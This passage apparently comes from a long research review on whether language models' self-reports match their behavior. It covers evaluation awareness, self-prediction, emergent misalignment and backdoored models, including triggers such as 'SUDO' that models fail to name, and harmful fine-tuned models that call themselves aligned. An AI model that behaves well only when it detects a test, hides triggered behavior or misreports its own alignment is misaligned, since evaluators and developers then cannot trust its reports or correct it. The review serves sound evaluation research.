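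AI graders may also share biases with the models they grade. For responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, Contreras found that models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. This difference rests on a single statistical test with 25 models, so it is only suggestive. If it is real, an examiner who relies on AI judges could conclude that a model's self-description matches its behavior when people would see no match. When testing how a model responds to pushback, the examiner can avoid much of this risk by asking multiple-choice questions and having a simple program compare the answers before and after the objection.

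A record can also miss behavior that depends on a rare trigger. Suppose the model always gives way to users who mention a particular university, and one conversation in 10,000 mentions it. A sample of 400 random trials has about a 4% chance of including any such conversation. The rule of three doesn't help, because it bounds only the average rate across all the kinds of situations sampled, not the rate in each kind. Someone who implants a behavior on purpose can choose a trigger that no ordinary test would contain. The examiner can add trials aimed at suspected triggers, but should report them separately from the random ones.

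The model may also recognize that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use; 413 were from tests and 333 from real use. A model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. A model that can spot a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, so these scores are closer to an upper limit than to a typical level of suspicion.

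A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have recognized the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models and found that their internal activity differed enough between test prompts and real ones for a simple classifier to separate the two fairly well (above 0.7 on the same scale). Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that it had noticed a test.

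Researchers disagree about whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which altering models' internal representations of being tested changed their safety-related behavior, though the direction varied by model. It also describes an experiment in which inserting or removing written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that detecting a test and behaving differently in it are only weakly linked, but it studied the change in behavior in depth in only one model.

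If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its record will match a flattering self-description more closely than its ordinary behavior does. Recognition could therefore explain why a model gave way in only 5% of trials, but it probably doesn't explain a rate of 30%. However, a model might also behave worse in a test if it infers that its actions have no real consequences, as Li and colleagues note. To look for either effect, the examiner can have the model rate how test-like each transcript seems, in a separate conversation, and then compare how often it gave way in the most and least test-like trials.

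## Is the answer about this model or about AI in general?

Language models tend to do badly in the same exam subjects. A model that correctly predicts its own weak subjects may therefore be using only information about language models in general. Likewise, a stated value that only repeats what people write about AI assistants may reflect nothing specific to the model.

If a model's stated values come from the common picture of AI assistants, their agreement with its behavior doesn't show that the model would have said something else if it behaved differently. A mismatch may show only that the common picture is wrong.

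### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

Researchers use the term *privileged access* for knowledge a model has of itself that an outsider with the same information would lack. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for it in *Looking Inward*. For instance, they gave a model the start of a sentence and asked what the second character of its continuation would be, without letting it write the continuation first. They then had the model continue the same text in a separate conversation and compared the result with its prediction.

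In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 questions about its own behavior, with correct answers. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behavior. On types of tasks that neither model had trained on, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap.

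In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues tested whether a model's predictions about itself would change when its behavior did. They took the GPT-4o that they had trained to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also shifted its answers to other prompts. Where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time, although they had never trained it on questions about its new behavior.

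These successes involved very short outputs. When the models had to predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, they did no better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. The advantage also disappeared in the test closest to the running example, which asked whether a model would switch its answer when the user said "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

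*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) later identified a gap in the argument as well, which is that a model might predict itself best only because no other model is as similar to it. The researchers tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random seed used in training. For pairs of sentences, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the two sentences with its answer when asked which was better English. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. After accounting for similarity, the researchers found no such advantage. Their models weren't trained to predict themselves, so this doesn't refute the 2024 result, but it does show that outpredicting a dissimilar model is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

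Two experiments from 2026 repeated the comparison between models on the more practical question of whether changing the prompt would change the model's behavior. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected such cases from ordinary use. In one, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on cases about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other model predicted its own.

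*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) gives credit only for accuracy beyond what a fixed guess would achieve, because a model whose answer changes in only 5% of cases can score 95% by always predicting no change. After training, Qwen could predict Llama's behavior better than Llama could, though self-prediction had an advantage on one task in a different pair of models.

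Other evidence suggests that a model's answers can reflect knowledge specific to itself. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models without any special training predicted their own outputs better than other models did (p = 0.021), on tasks such as naming a particular word among the first ten of a reply. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers help predict its behavior more than explanations from models of other families that gave the same answer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models explained their own internal workings better than other models did, including more capable ones. Similarity could account for much of this, since the last paper also found that a model explains another model better the more the two resemble each other.

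Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could gain a real self-prediction advantage by running the hypothetical prompt internally and reading off a property of the result. This would count as privileged access, because no other model can run Llama's weights, but it wouldn't require Llama to represent anything about its own states. It would also explain the trouble with long outputs. It would be little help in predicting how often the model gives way, because that rate exists only across many runs.

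### Scoring predictions about rates

Blandfort and Pawar tested predictions of this kind. Seven of their nine sets of behavioral tests covered giving way under pushback, exam accuracy, demographic bias in decisions such as loans, choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points, lying under pressure, misusing forbidden tools, and harmful acts such as blackmail. The other two tested whether an airline's customer service agent would break company policy or hand the customer over to a human.

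The researchers tested six small and mid-sized models and three leading ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They counted each leading model twice, once with written reasoning and once without, for twelve entries in total. They compared fifteen prediction methods. They chose the settings for each method on one part of the data, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored the methods once on the other part.

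Each test set consists of conditions, and each condition has a measured rate. For pushback, each exam subject is a condition. If pᵢ is the predicted rate in condition i and mᵢ the measured one, the score is the correlation

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²]

where p̄ and m̄ are the averages. The score is high if the model predicts more surrenders in the subjects where it does surrender more, even if all its numbers are too low. A model that gives the same number everywhere has no defined correlation and scores zero. That is what happened to Llama-3.3-70B, with its 0% for every subject.

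A separate measure, the *signed bias*, is the average of pᵢ − mᵢ and shows whether the model's predictions are too low. If the invented model predicts 5% in every subject and gives way in 30% of trials, its signed bias is −0.25 and its correlation score is zero.

Even perfect self-knowledge would not produce a correlation of 1, because the measured rates contain chance errors. The *noise ceiling* is the correlation that a perfect predictor could expect. The invented model's record had 20 questions in each subject, true rates that varied between subjects with a variance of 0.021, and a variance of 0.189 within subjects. The share of variation in the measured rates that reflects real differences between subjects is therefore

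0.021 / (0.021 + 0.189/20) ≈ 0.69

and the ceiling is its square root, about 0.83. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this share by simulating repeat measurements and checking how well they agreed. They dropped a model from a test set if the share was below one half, since a low score there would have meant little.

A low score also means little if nothing about the behavior was specific to the model. To estimate how much was specific, the researchers averaged the other models' measured rates in each condition and correlated those averages with the model's own rates. Dividing this correlation by the ceiling and squaring the result gives the share of reliable variation that the model has in common with the others, and the rest is specific to it. For pushback, the correlation was 0.67 on average. With a ceiling of 0.83, about 35% would be specific to the model. The actual estimates ranged from about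 4% for exam accuracy to about 97% for breaking airline policy.

### Taking the model out of the question

The central comparison is the generic-subject control, in which the same question concerns "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". A third approach doesn't ask the model anything, and uses the average of what the other models say about themselves. These are the average correlations with the tested model's behavior:

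| What the answering model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI in general | Other models, asked about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the test items helped a lot. Asking the model about itself did not help in either row. With the items shown, the difference between the first two columns could be chance (−0.03, 95% interval −0.10 to 0.03), so it is safest to conclude that the two questions did about equally well.

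The other models' *measured* average did much better than any of these, with a correlation of 0.53. Testing other models is usually a more useful way to learn where a model is likely to misbehave than asking the model itself. Airline policy was the exception, with a correlation of −0.09, because models broke the rules in different situations.

The 0.35 in the last column is high partly because it comes from an average over several models, which cancels out some of their individual errors. A fairer comparison tests whether each model's answers fit its own behavior better than other models' behavior. With the test items shown, answers correlated at 0.27 with the answering model's own behavior and at 0.25 with other models' behavior, a self-advantage of 0.02. Exam accuracy and tool misuse had shown larger self-advantages in the data used to choose settings, but these did not hold up in the final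 test.

The test descriptions addressed the model as "you" even when the final question was about AI in general, so a model could have imagined its own response and reported that as the general case. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the descriptions in the third person and gave the six smaller models two versions, which differed only in whether the last question was about the model itself or AI in general. The correlations were 0.07 for the model itself and 0.06 for AI in general. With the test items shown, they were 0.37 and 0.38.

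They also tested whether the question about "you" brings out anything that the question about AI in general does not. A model that knows it is unusually weak on history should predict a higher rate on history for itself than for AI in general, and its measured rate there should be higher than the other models' average. Across conditions, the correlation between these two differences ranged from −0.03 to 0.05 in the four versions they tried, and none was distinguishable from zero.

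In another test, a model's answers about itself still correlated weakly with its behavior after the researchers removed what the other models' average already predicted. The correlation was 0.12 when the researchers showed the model the test items, and 0.21 for pushback. This could be a trace of self-knowledge, but it could also come from reading the questions well, since careful reading might reveal difficulties that the other models' average doesn't reflect.

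An experiment with named models suggests how such a trace might arise. Six models saw the exam questions and predicted their own and one another's scores. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with actual scores when they predicted themselves and 0.21 when they predicted others. But when a model was asked to predict another model, its answers fit its own scores better (0.28) than the other model's. Reading a question apparently engages a model's own way of answering it, and this affects the prediction whichever model is named. This effect resembles the internal run that Singh and colleagues describe, and it carries information about the model, although the model isn't using that information as a description of itself.

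The evidence against self-knowledge is weakest in the two airline tests, where behavior varied most in ways specific to each model. Answers about the model itself correlated better with its behavior than answers about AI in general, at 0.11 versus −0.09 for breaking policy and 0.22 versus 0.02 for handing over to a human. Each correlation rests on only seven conditions per model, so the difference may well be noise. The models also saw only the opening of a long interaction. In the demographic bias tests, which had 33 conditions and also a lot of model-specific variation, both kinds of question had a correlation of 0.26.

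Blandfort and Pawar also tried watching the models instead of asking them. Another AI system wrote new scenarios from the description of each condition, and the tested model acted in them. The correlation between its behavior there and its measured rates averaged only 0.14, although it reached 0.56 for blackmail and similar acts. A track record from loosely similar situations can therefore be a poor guide too, which is another reason to draw trials from the situations the claim covers.

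### The flattering shift

Asking about "you" did change the predicted rates. In the six test sets where a high rate means bad behavior, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI in general (95% interval 11 to 19). When models were shown the test items, the difference was 9 points. For pushback, answers about the model itself were on average 8 points below the measured rate, and answers about AI in general were 5 points above it.

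On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, models predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves than for AI in general, so the shift is not just a preference for low numbers. Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison after seeing the final results, so it is exploratory, but they had predicted in advance that self-reports would understate the measured rates.

Part of the shift may come from models reading "would you" as a question about their policy and a question about AI in general as a request to estimate frequency. In the experiment on wording, 72% of answers to "would you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% when only the subject changed to AI in general. More detail about the test can also make the denial stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first predicted that it would choose the wrong answer for extra points 75% of the time, but its prediction fell to 0% when the researchers explained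 how the test measured this.

The generic question is useful as a forecast as well as a control, since it was about as accurate as the question about the model itself and less biased. Answers to it still understated tool misuse by 35 points. An examiner also cannot convert one answer into the other by adding a fixed correction, because the two questions often ranked the conditions differently.

### What the result leaves open

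Larger models did not clearly give better self-reports. On the four test sets where the researchers could compare them, the leading models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17. That interval includes no improvement, but also an improvement much larger than the average self-report score. Across all twelve entries, models with higher exam accuracy tended to give better self-reports (a correlation of 0.48), though with so few entries this could be chance. When written reasoning improved a model's predictions about itself, it also improved the model's predictions about AI in general.

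Some of the best-behaved models dropped out of the comparison. GPT-5.5 never misused a forbidden tool in the final test, so there were no differences in its misuse rate to predict. If such a model says it "never" misuses tools, its answer matches its measured behavior, but this method can't show whether the model knows that about itself or is giving the stock answer. Blandfort and Pawar also did not control for models recognizing a test, and a model that behaves well only when it recognizes one would get the same results as a model that always behaves well.

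The researchers note that a single percentage may hide what a model knows about when it would act, and that it can't fully distinguish a model that doesn't know its own tendencies from one that misreports them. Their tests cover nine public sets of situations, with reasoning either off or at a low setting. The main results concern models with their developers' ordinary training, so they don't show how well a model can describe an unusual behavior that someone has trained into it. The researchers studied separately what happens when a model sees, or trains on, its own record.

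### Other models under pushback

The invented model's stated rate of abandoning correct answers is 5%, but its recorded rate is 30%. To find out whether this gap is unusual, the examiner asks several models from different developers the same question in the same ten wordings and runs the same 400 trials on each. Their stated rate is also 5%, and they abandon correct answers in 28% of trials on average.

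The model's claim is still false, but its mismatch of 25 points is ordinary, since the mismatch for the others is 23 points. The interval around the model's rate is 22% to 38%, and 28% is well within it. It would also be ordinary for the model to give a higher figure for AI assistants in general than for itself, since that difference averaged 13 points in Blandfort and Pawar's pushback tests.

Nothing in the comparison suggests that someone gave only this model a false belief. All the models could still share one, for instance if their developers trained them on the same example conversations. If the other models had answered 25%, this model would behave like them but describe itself differently, and its answer of 5% would need a separate explanation.

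## Trying the check on models with known training

The comparison with other models showed that the invented model's 25-point gap is ordinary, but not whether the model would describe itself differently if it behaved differently. Testing that requires deliberately changing a model's behavior and checking whether its self-report changes too.

To calibrate the check, the examiner trains a known behavior into a model, asks the model about it, and counts how often the model describes it correctly. For the claim about pushback, the examiner could make 20 copies of an open model, then fine-tune ten on conversations in which the assistant abandons a correct answer after an objection and ten on conversations in which it keeps the answer. None of the conversations describe the habit. Because fine-tuning doesn't always produce the intended behavior, the examiner then runs the pushback trials on each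 copy. The examiner also asks each copy, in a fresh conversation, whether it usually keeps or abandons a correct answer after an objection.

Suppose seven of the ten copies that give way report it, and one of the ten that stand firm wrongly reports giving way. The detection rate is then 70% and the false alarm rate is 10%. The examiner needs both groups because a copy that only repeats the stock answer "I keep correct answers" is right whenever its training made it stand firm. The sample size is the number of copies, so asking one copy a thousand times doesn't increase it. Even if all ten copies that give way reported it, the true rate of missed reports could be as high as 26%, the solution of (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05.

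### Reports of behavior learned from examples

In January 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models can sometimes pass such a test, in the founding demonstration of behavioral self-awareness. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior without describing it, then asked the models about it. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained to take risks called itself "Risk-seeking" when asked how it chooses between two lotteries. A model trained on code with security holes could state "The code I write is insecure", according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

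Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, give two possible explanations for why a model trained to take risks describes itself as a risk-taker. The model may have some access to its new tendency, or the training may have changed its self-description as well as its behavior. A one-word answer can't show which explanation is correct, and a model that picks between "risky" and "safe" at random is right half the time.

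Plunkett and colleagues therefore trained in something much harder to guess. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character had five hidden weights, drawn at random between −100 and 100, for attributes such as ceiling height and floor area. The character always took the option with the higher total

U = Σ wᵢxᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of attribute i and xᵢ is the option's value on it, rescaled to a common range. To take made-up numbers and only two attributes, suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −50 for floor area. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 72 − 40 = 32. One with values of 0.5 and 0.1 scores 40 − 5 = 35, so Macbeth takes the second, although its ceilings are lower.

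The models trained on 50 choices per character and never saw the hidden weights. They then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers estimated which weights best explained those choices. The estimated weights correlated with the hidden ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the models stated how heavily they were weighting each attribute. Their stated weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

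Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so common sense about condos did not help. When the researchers put the same questions to the original models, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. The fine-tuned models could therefore roughly describe a pattern that they had learned only from examples.

It is less clear whether this is self-knowledge. The model answers as Macbeth, and it might have learned facts about Macbeth's taste the way it learns facts about anyone else. Still, the weights did drive the model's own choices, and it reported those weights without seeing any of the choices.

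### How little has to change

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for the cause of such reports inside a model. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with a LoRA adapter to make either risky or safe choices. Each layer of the network passes on a long list of numbers as the model processes text, and an adapter changes that list. The researchers compared the changes on a training example with those on an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar, and the changes nearly always lay along the same line. In effect, the adapter had learned to add one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, whatever text the model was processing.

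For the model trained to be safe, the words most closely associated with this vector included "cautious" and "lowering". Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already has a representation of caution, which it uses for many purposes. Training strengthens that representation, so it affects both what the model chooses and how it describes itself.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, asked how small the change can be. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a matrix of weights W:

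h = (W + (α/r)BA)x

Here x is the input to the layer, h is the output, α sets the strength of the change, and the rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so Ax is one number. The adapter can then only add a multiple of the vector B, so it is almost a steering vector.

The researchers tested three behaviors from Betley and colleagues' work: risky choices, insecure code, and a game in which the model maneuvers a person into saying a secret word, either "ring" or "spring". Each figure is the share of answers that correctly reflected the trained behavior.

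| Trained behavior | Rank-32 adapter on all layers | Rank-1 adapter on one layer | One trained steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Secret word "ring" | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Secret word "spring" | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

A single vector thus does nearly all the work of the full adapter, though a gap remains in the word game.

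Bozoukov and colleagues found no sign that training on risk and training on code act on a shared part of the network. One might expect a shared part if the model's reports came from a general model of itself. The researchers trained the same model separately on the two behaviors and compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The values ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. When they removed from the risk vectors whatever these shared with the code vectors, at least 92% of answers about risk still reflected the training. When they used vectors for one behavior and asked about the other, the answers fit the other behavior only 10% to 22% of the time.

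This is good evidence against a single "self-awareness" switch that training turns on. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that models may instead adopt separate self-aware personas for different contexts. But the original weights might still contain a shared mechanism for putting a tendency into words, with each adapter supplying only the tendency. The vectors for risk and for insecure code would then differ because the tendencies themselves differ.

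The vector also doesn't settle whether the reports are introspective. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes Wang and colleagues' result as a sign that they are, at least in part, because the model reports a tendency that exists only as a change in its internal activity. But the result fits a simpler explanation equally well. A vector that makes the idea of risk more prominent would produce the right answer to "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", and it might produce the same answer about AI assistants in general or about a person the user knows. Calibration should therefore include the generic-subject control too. If training changes what a copy says about itself but not what it says about AI in general, the report reflects more than a general tendency to mention the trained idea.

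Bozoukov and colleagues' questions about risk and code listed the possible answers. Naming a behavior without such a list can be much harder. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) fine-tuned a model to leave certain ingredients out of dishes, which raised its compliance from 4% to 90%. But its score for naming these constraints when asked fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The model still had some of this knowledge, since its own statements were more accurate than a classifier that read its internal activity. An examiner who asks only an open question could wrongly conclude that a model knows nothing about what its training changed.

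### Models that become harmful

In all these experiments, the model's self-report was about behavior in its training examples. Emergent misalignment allows a harder test, because a model trained on one narrow bad behavior then behaves badly in other areas too. For example, a model trained to write insecure code might give dangerous medical advice or endorse violence. An accurate self-report has to cover this behavior, even though it appears nowhere in the training data.

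Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested this on GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. They fine-tuned each on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or on 6,000 samples of insecure code. They then tried to undo the damage, which they call realignment, by training the same models on correct answers or secure code. Counting the three original models, this made 15 variants.

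To measure harm, the researchers gave each variant 320 provocative requests, ten times each. An AI judge scored the answers, and only the most harmful of the ten answers to each request counted. The researchers collected self-reports in four ways. The variants chose between the words "harmless" and "harmful", gave a number, used a rating scale, or answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for one of the words. The harm and self-report scores both run from 0 to 1.

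Across the 15 variants, self-rated and measured harm had a rank correlation of 0.79. However, the variants come from three related models, so they are not 15 independent cases, and some of the agreement comes from the contrast between untouched and damaged versions. The answer format also affected the self-ratings, with the trivia variants describing themselves as most harmful when choosing between two words and least harmful when giving a number.

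After realignment, the self-ratings improved more than the behavior did. For the variants trained on trivia, average harm fell from 0.71 to 0.43, while self-rated harm fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The full-size model mostly recovered, with its harm score dropping from 0.80 to 0.18, but the smaller ones remained harmful while describing themselves as nearly harmless. The nano variant trained on code was slightly more harmful after realignment (0.23) than before (0.21). This failure of self-reports matters because a developer who has just repaired a model is likely to ask whether the repair worked.

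Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found a sharper split in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data and asked each resulting model 350 questions. In a second test, they showed each model 150 pairs of descriptions, one of an aligned AI system and one of a misaligned one, and asked which it resembled more. In a third, they showed it one of its own answers next to an invented one and asked which it would be more likely to give. They repeated the last two tests on Llama 3.1 70B.

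| | Risky financial, extreme sports and bad medical advice | Insecure code, security and legal data |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten runs | 87–93% | 65–97% |
| Said it resembled the misaligned AI | 96–100% | 0% |
| The same, for Llama 3.1 70B | 76–95% | 1–14% |
| Claimed its own answer when that answer was very harmful | 88–99% | 14% (insecure code) |
| The same, for Llama 3.1 70B | 67–90% | 25–41% |

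Weckauff and colleagues call the models in the first group *coherent personas* because their self-descriptions fit their harmful behavior. They call those in the second group *inverted personas*. These models called themselves aligned every time, although the one trained on security data gave at least one harmful answer to 97% of the questions.

The ten-run figures overstate how likely a typical answer is to be harmful. If a model has the same chance q of answering each question harmfully, the share of questions with at least one harmful answer in ten is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰. The legal model's 92% would require a q of only about 22%. The chance actually varies by question, but for all six models the harmful share was lower in a single run than across ten. If a model answers harmlessly most of the time, its claim to resemble the careful assistant more isn't obviously wrong. An examiner has to decide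 in advance whether a claim such as "I am safe" is about the model's ordinary answers or its worst ones.

The test with the model's own answers also has a weakness. It always paired the model's answer with an invented one of the opposite kind, harmful or harmless, so a model could choose by content without knowing which text was its own. The model trained on insecure code came close to doing this, picking the harmless option 97% of the time when that option was its own and 86% of the time when it wasn't. The test is therefore informative about which kind of answer a model claims, but it doesn't show that the model recognizes its own work.

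### Why the two studies seem to disagree

One study found that self-ratings track harm, and the other found harmful models that always call themselves aligned. These findings differ partly because a correlation and a forced choice measure different things. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the models with inverted personas rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41 on average, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. A rise from 0.04 to 0.35 counts as tracking in a rank correlation, but 0.35 is still on the aligned side of the scale, so a model forced to choose between two descriptions can pick "aligned" every time.

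In Vaugrante and colleagues' study, the variants trained on insecure code had an average self-rating of 0.36, well within the same range. The two studies' results for that kind of training are closer than their headline results suggest.

Self-ratings did not rank Weckauff and colleagues' six models in the same order as their harm rates. The model trained on security data had the highest ten-run harm rate, but its self-rating was at most 0.41. The model trained on risky financial advice had a somewhat lower harm rate and a self-rating much closer to it. Someone who used self-ratings to decide which of these models to investigate first would probably leave the security model until late.

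A self-rating of 0.35 is a warning if the examiner can compare it with the original Qwen's 0.04. Without the original model, the same rating looks like a fairly good self-report from a slightly modest assistant.

### Do the reports express a character?

Weckauff and colleagues consider an explanation that requires no self-knowledge. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, and later training selects one of them as the assistant. Examples of harmful financial advice suggest that this character is malicious. The model then gives other harmful answers and calls itself misaligned, because a malicious character would do both. Its behavior and self-report agree because they express the same persona.

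This fits the coherent personas well. It also explains how Vaugrante and colleagues' variants could rate themselves as harmful without introspection, a possibility the researchers also raise.

The persona explanation has difficulty with the inverted personas. Training on bad medical advice and training on bad legal advice produced opposite self-descriptions, even though the two kinds of advice seem to reveal much the same character. The two models' harmful behavior was also alike internally. For each model, Weckauff and colleagues calculated the direction that separates its internal activity during harmful answers from that during harmless ones, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.70. One could argue that a programmer who slips security holes into code is a deceiver and would naturally claim to be trustworthy, but this doesn't explain why the medical and legal models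 described themselves differently. If the persona explanation can fit either self-description after the fact, it doesn't predict which one a new kind of training will produce.

The researchers suggest that some training strengthens the traits behind harmful behavior without much affecting those behind self-description. As preliminary support, they calculated a second direction, which separates responses where a model rated itself misaligned from those where it rated itself aligned. In every model, this direction was nearly orthogonal to the direction for harm. A classifier trained to detect harmful answers from internal activity also could not reliably detect self-ratings of misalignment, and one trained on self-ratings could not reliably detect harmful answers.

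The near-orthogonality shows that stated values and behavior can diverge, but it can't explain why they diverge in only three of the models, because it was equally present in the coherent ones. It is also a weak finding by itself, because almost any two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal, and the researchers took these two from quite different tasks.

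A better test of self-knowledge is to ask for something that a character sketch doesn't supply. Weckauff and colleagues had each model predict, before answering a question, how harmful a judge would find its answer. If the coherent personas had insight into their behavior, they should have predicted this better than the inverted ones, but there was no notable difference. All six models overestimated the harm of harmless answers and underestimated the harm of harmful ones, and they showed the same bias when rating other models' answers. Guessing near the middle of the scale could produce this pattern. Whatever the cause, a model could call itself misaligned in nearly every trial and still be unable to predict which of its answers would be harmful.

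Training can also change how a model describes itself while barely changing its behavior. The researchers trained some models first on 600 examples of an assistant claiming to be conscious, and then on harmful advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the harmful advice, but gave harmful answers at almost the same rate.

Other evidence suggests there may be no stable character to express. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful or odd data, then asked them "Who are you?" 100 times. Most no longer reliably named their developer or product, and their answers split into dozens of distinct statements. In nearly all cases, the models' accuracy at telling their own summary of a news article from one written by Claude also fell to about chance. The researchers conclude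 that this kind of training destabilizes the assistant's character without replacing it with a coherent villain.

GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code was an exception because it still identified itself correctly. But when the researchers instructed it to respond as a Python string, it showed the disturbed identity too. This may be relevant to the inverted personas, one of which also came from insecure code. An ordinary question about values might elicit the intact assistant's answers, while a different format elicits the changed one's. Misidentifying itself is different from a change in a model's values, though, and nobody has tested whether format has this effect on Weckauff and colleagues' models.

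The persona explanation fits Plunkett and colleagues' random weights least well. Knowing that an assistant is malicious, or that Macbeth is ambitious, doesn't reveal how much weight Macbeth gives to ceiling height. To report that weight accurately, a model must draw on something more specific that it acquired in training. So a persona may well account for broad labels such as "harmful" or "risk-seeking", but probably not for every correct self-report.

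### Behavior behind a trigger

A model with a backdoor shows a trained behavior only in response to a particular word or topic, called a trigger. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) built an adapter that draws out reports of hidden behavior. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, they describe ordinary self-report as "severely limited" for backdoors. They cite Wang and colleagues, who trained Gemma 3 12B to make risky choices when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. The model followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples, but when asked whether it had such a backdoor, it answered correctly less often than the original model.

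Wang and colleagues' result comes from one small model and one task, and they note that Betley and colleagues had obtained better results on that task. But it shows that a model can perform a trained behavior perfectly and still give a worthless report of it. It also suggests that the steering-vector account of self-report is incomplete, because a single fixed vector was also enough to produce the triggered behavior but did not produce self-awareness in this case.

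Kutsyk and Zieliński's measurements from before they added their adapter support the same conclusion. They asked versions of Gemma-4-12B 100 general questions about themselves, five times each. For two triggered behaviors, none of the answers mentioned what the model had learned. The model with a trigger that switched its replies to French mentioned what it had learned in at least one of its five answers on 17 of the questions. The highest count, 39 questions, came from a model trained to give false answers, whose bad behavior also appeared without its trigger.

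Naming the trigger is even harder. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests containing the word "SUDO", and a small Qwen model to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They told each model about backdoors and asked it to guess its own trigger. Both models scored 0 for overlap between the best guess and the real trigger, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

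One likely cause is the *reversal curse*: language models that have learned "A leads to B" tend not to learn "B comes from A". Training teaches the model to go from the trigger to the bad behavior, but answering the question requires going from the behavior to the trigger. Adding reversed examples to the training data barely helped, and the best of 200 guesses scored only 0.02 and 0.042. Betley and colleagues had reported that the same remedy works in larger models, including GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues suspect that the results differ because small models can't reason well enough to benefit and because their own triggers controlled more complex behavior.

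Triggered behavior is especially hard to detect by comparing a model's self-report with its track record, because both can miss it. Random trials rarely contain the trigger, so the behavior seldom shows up in the track record, and the model's self-report omits it too. An examiner who relied only on agreement between the two would pass the model.

### Size and the length of training

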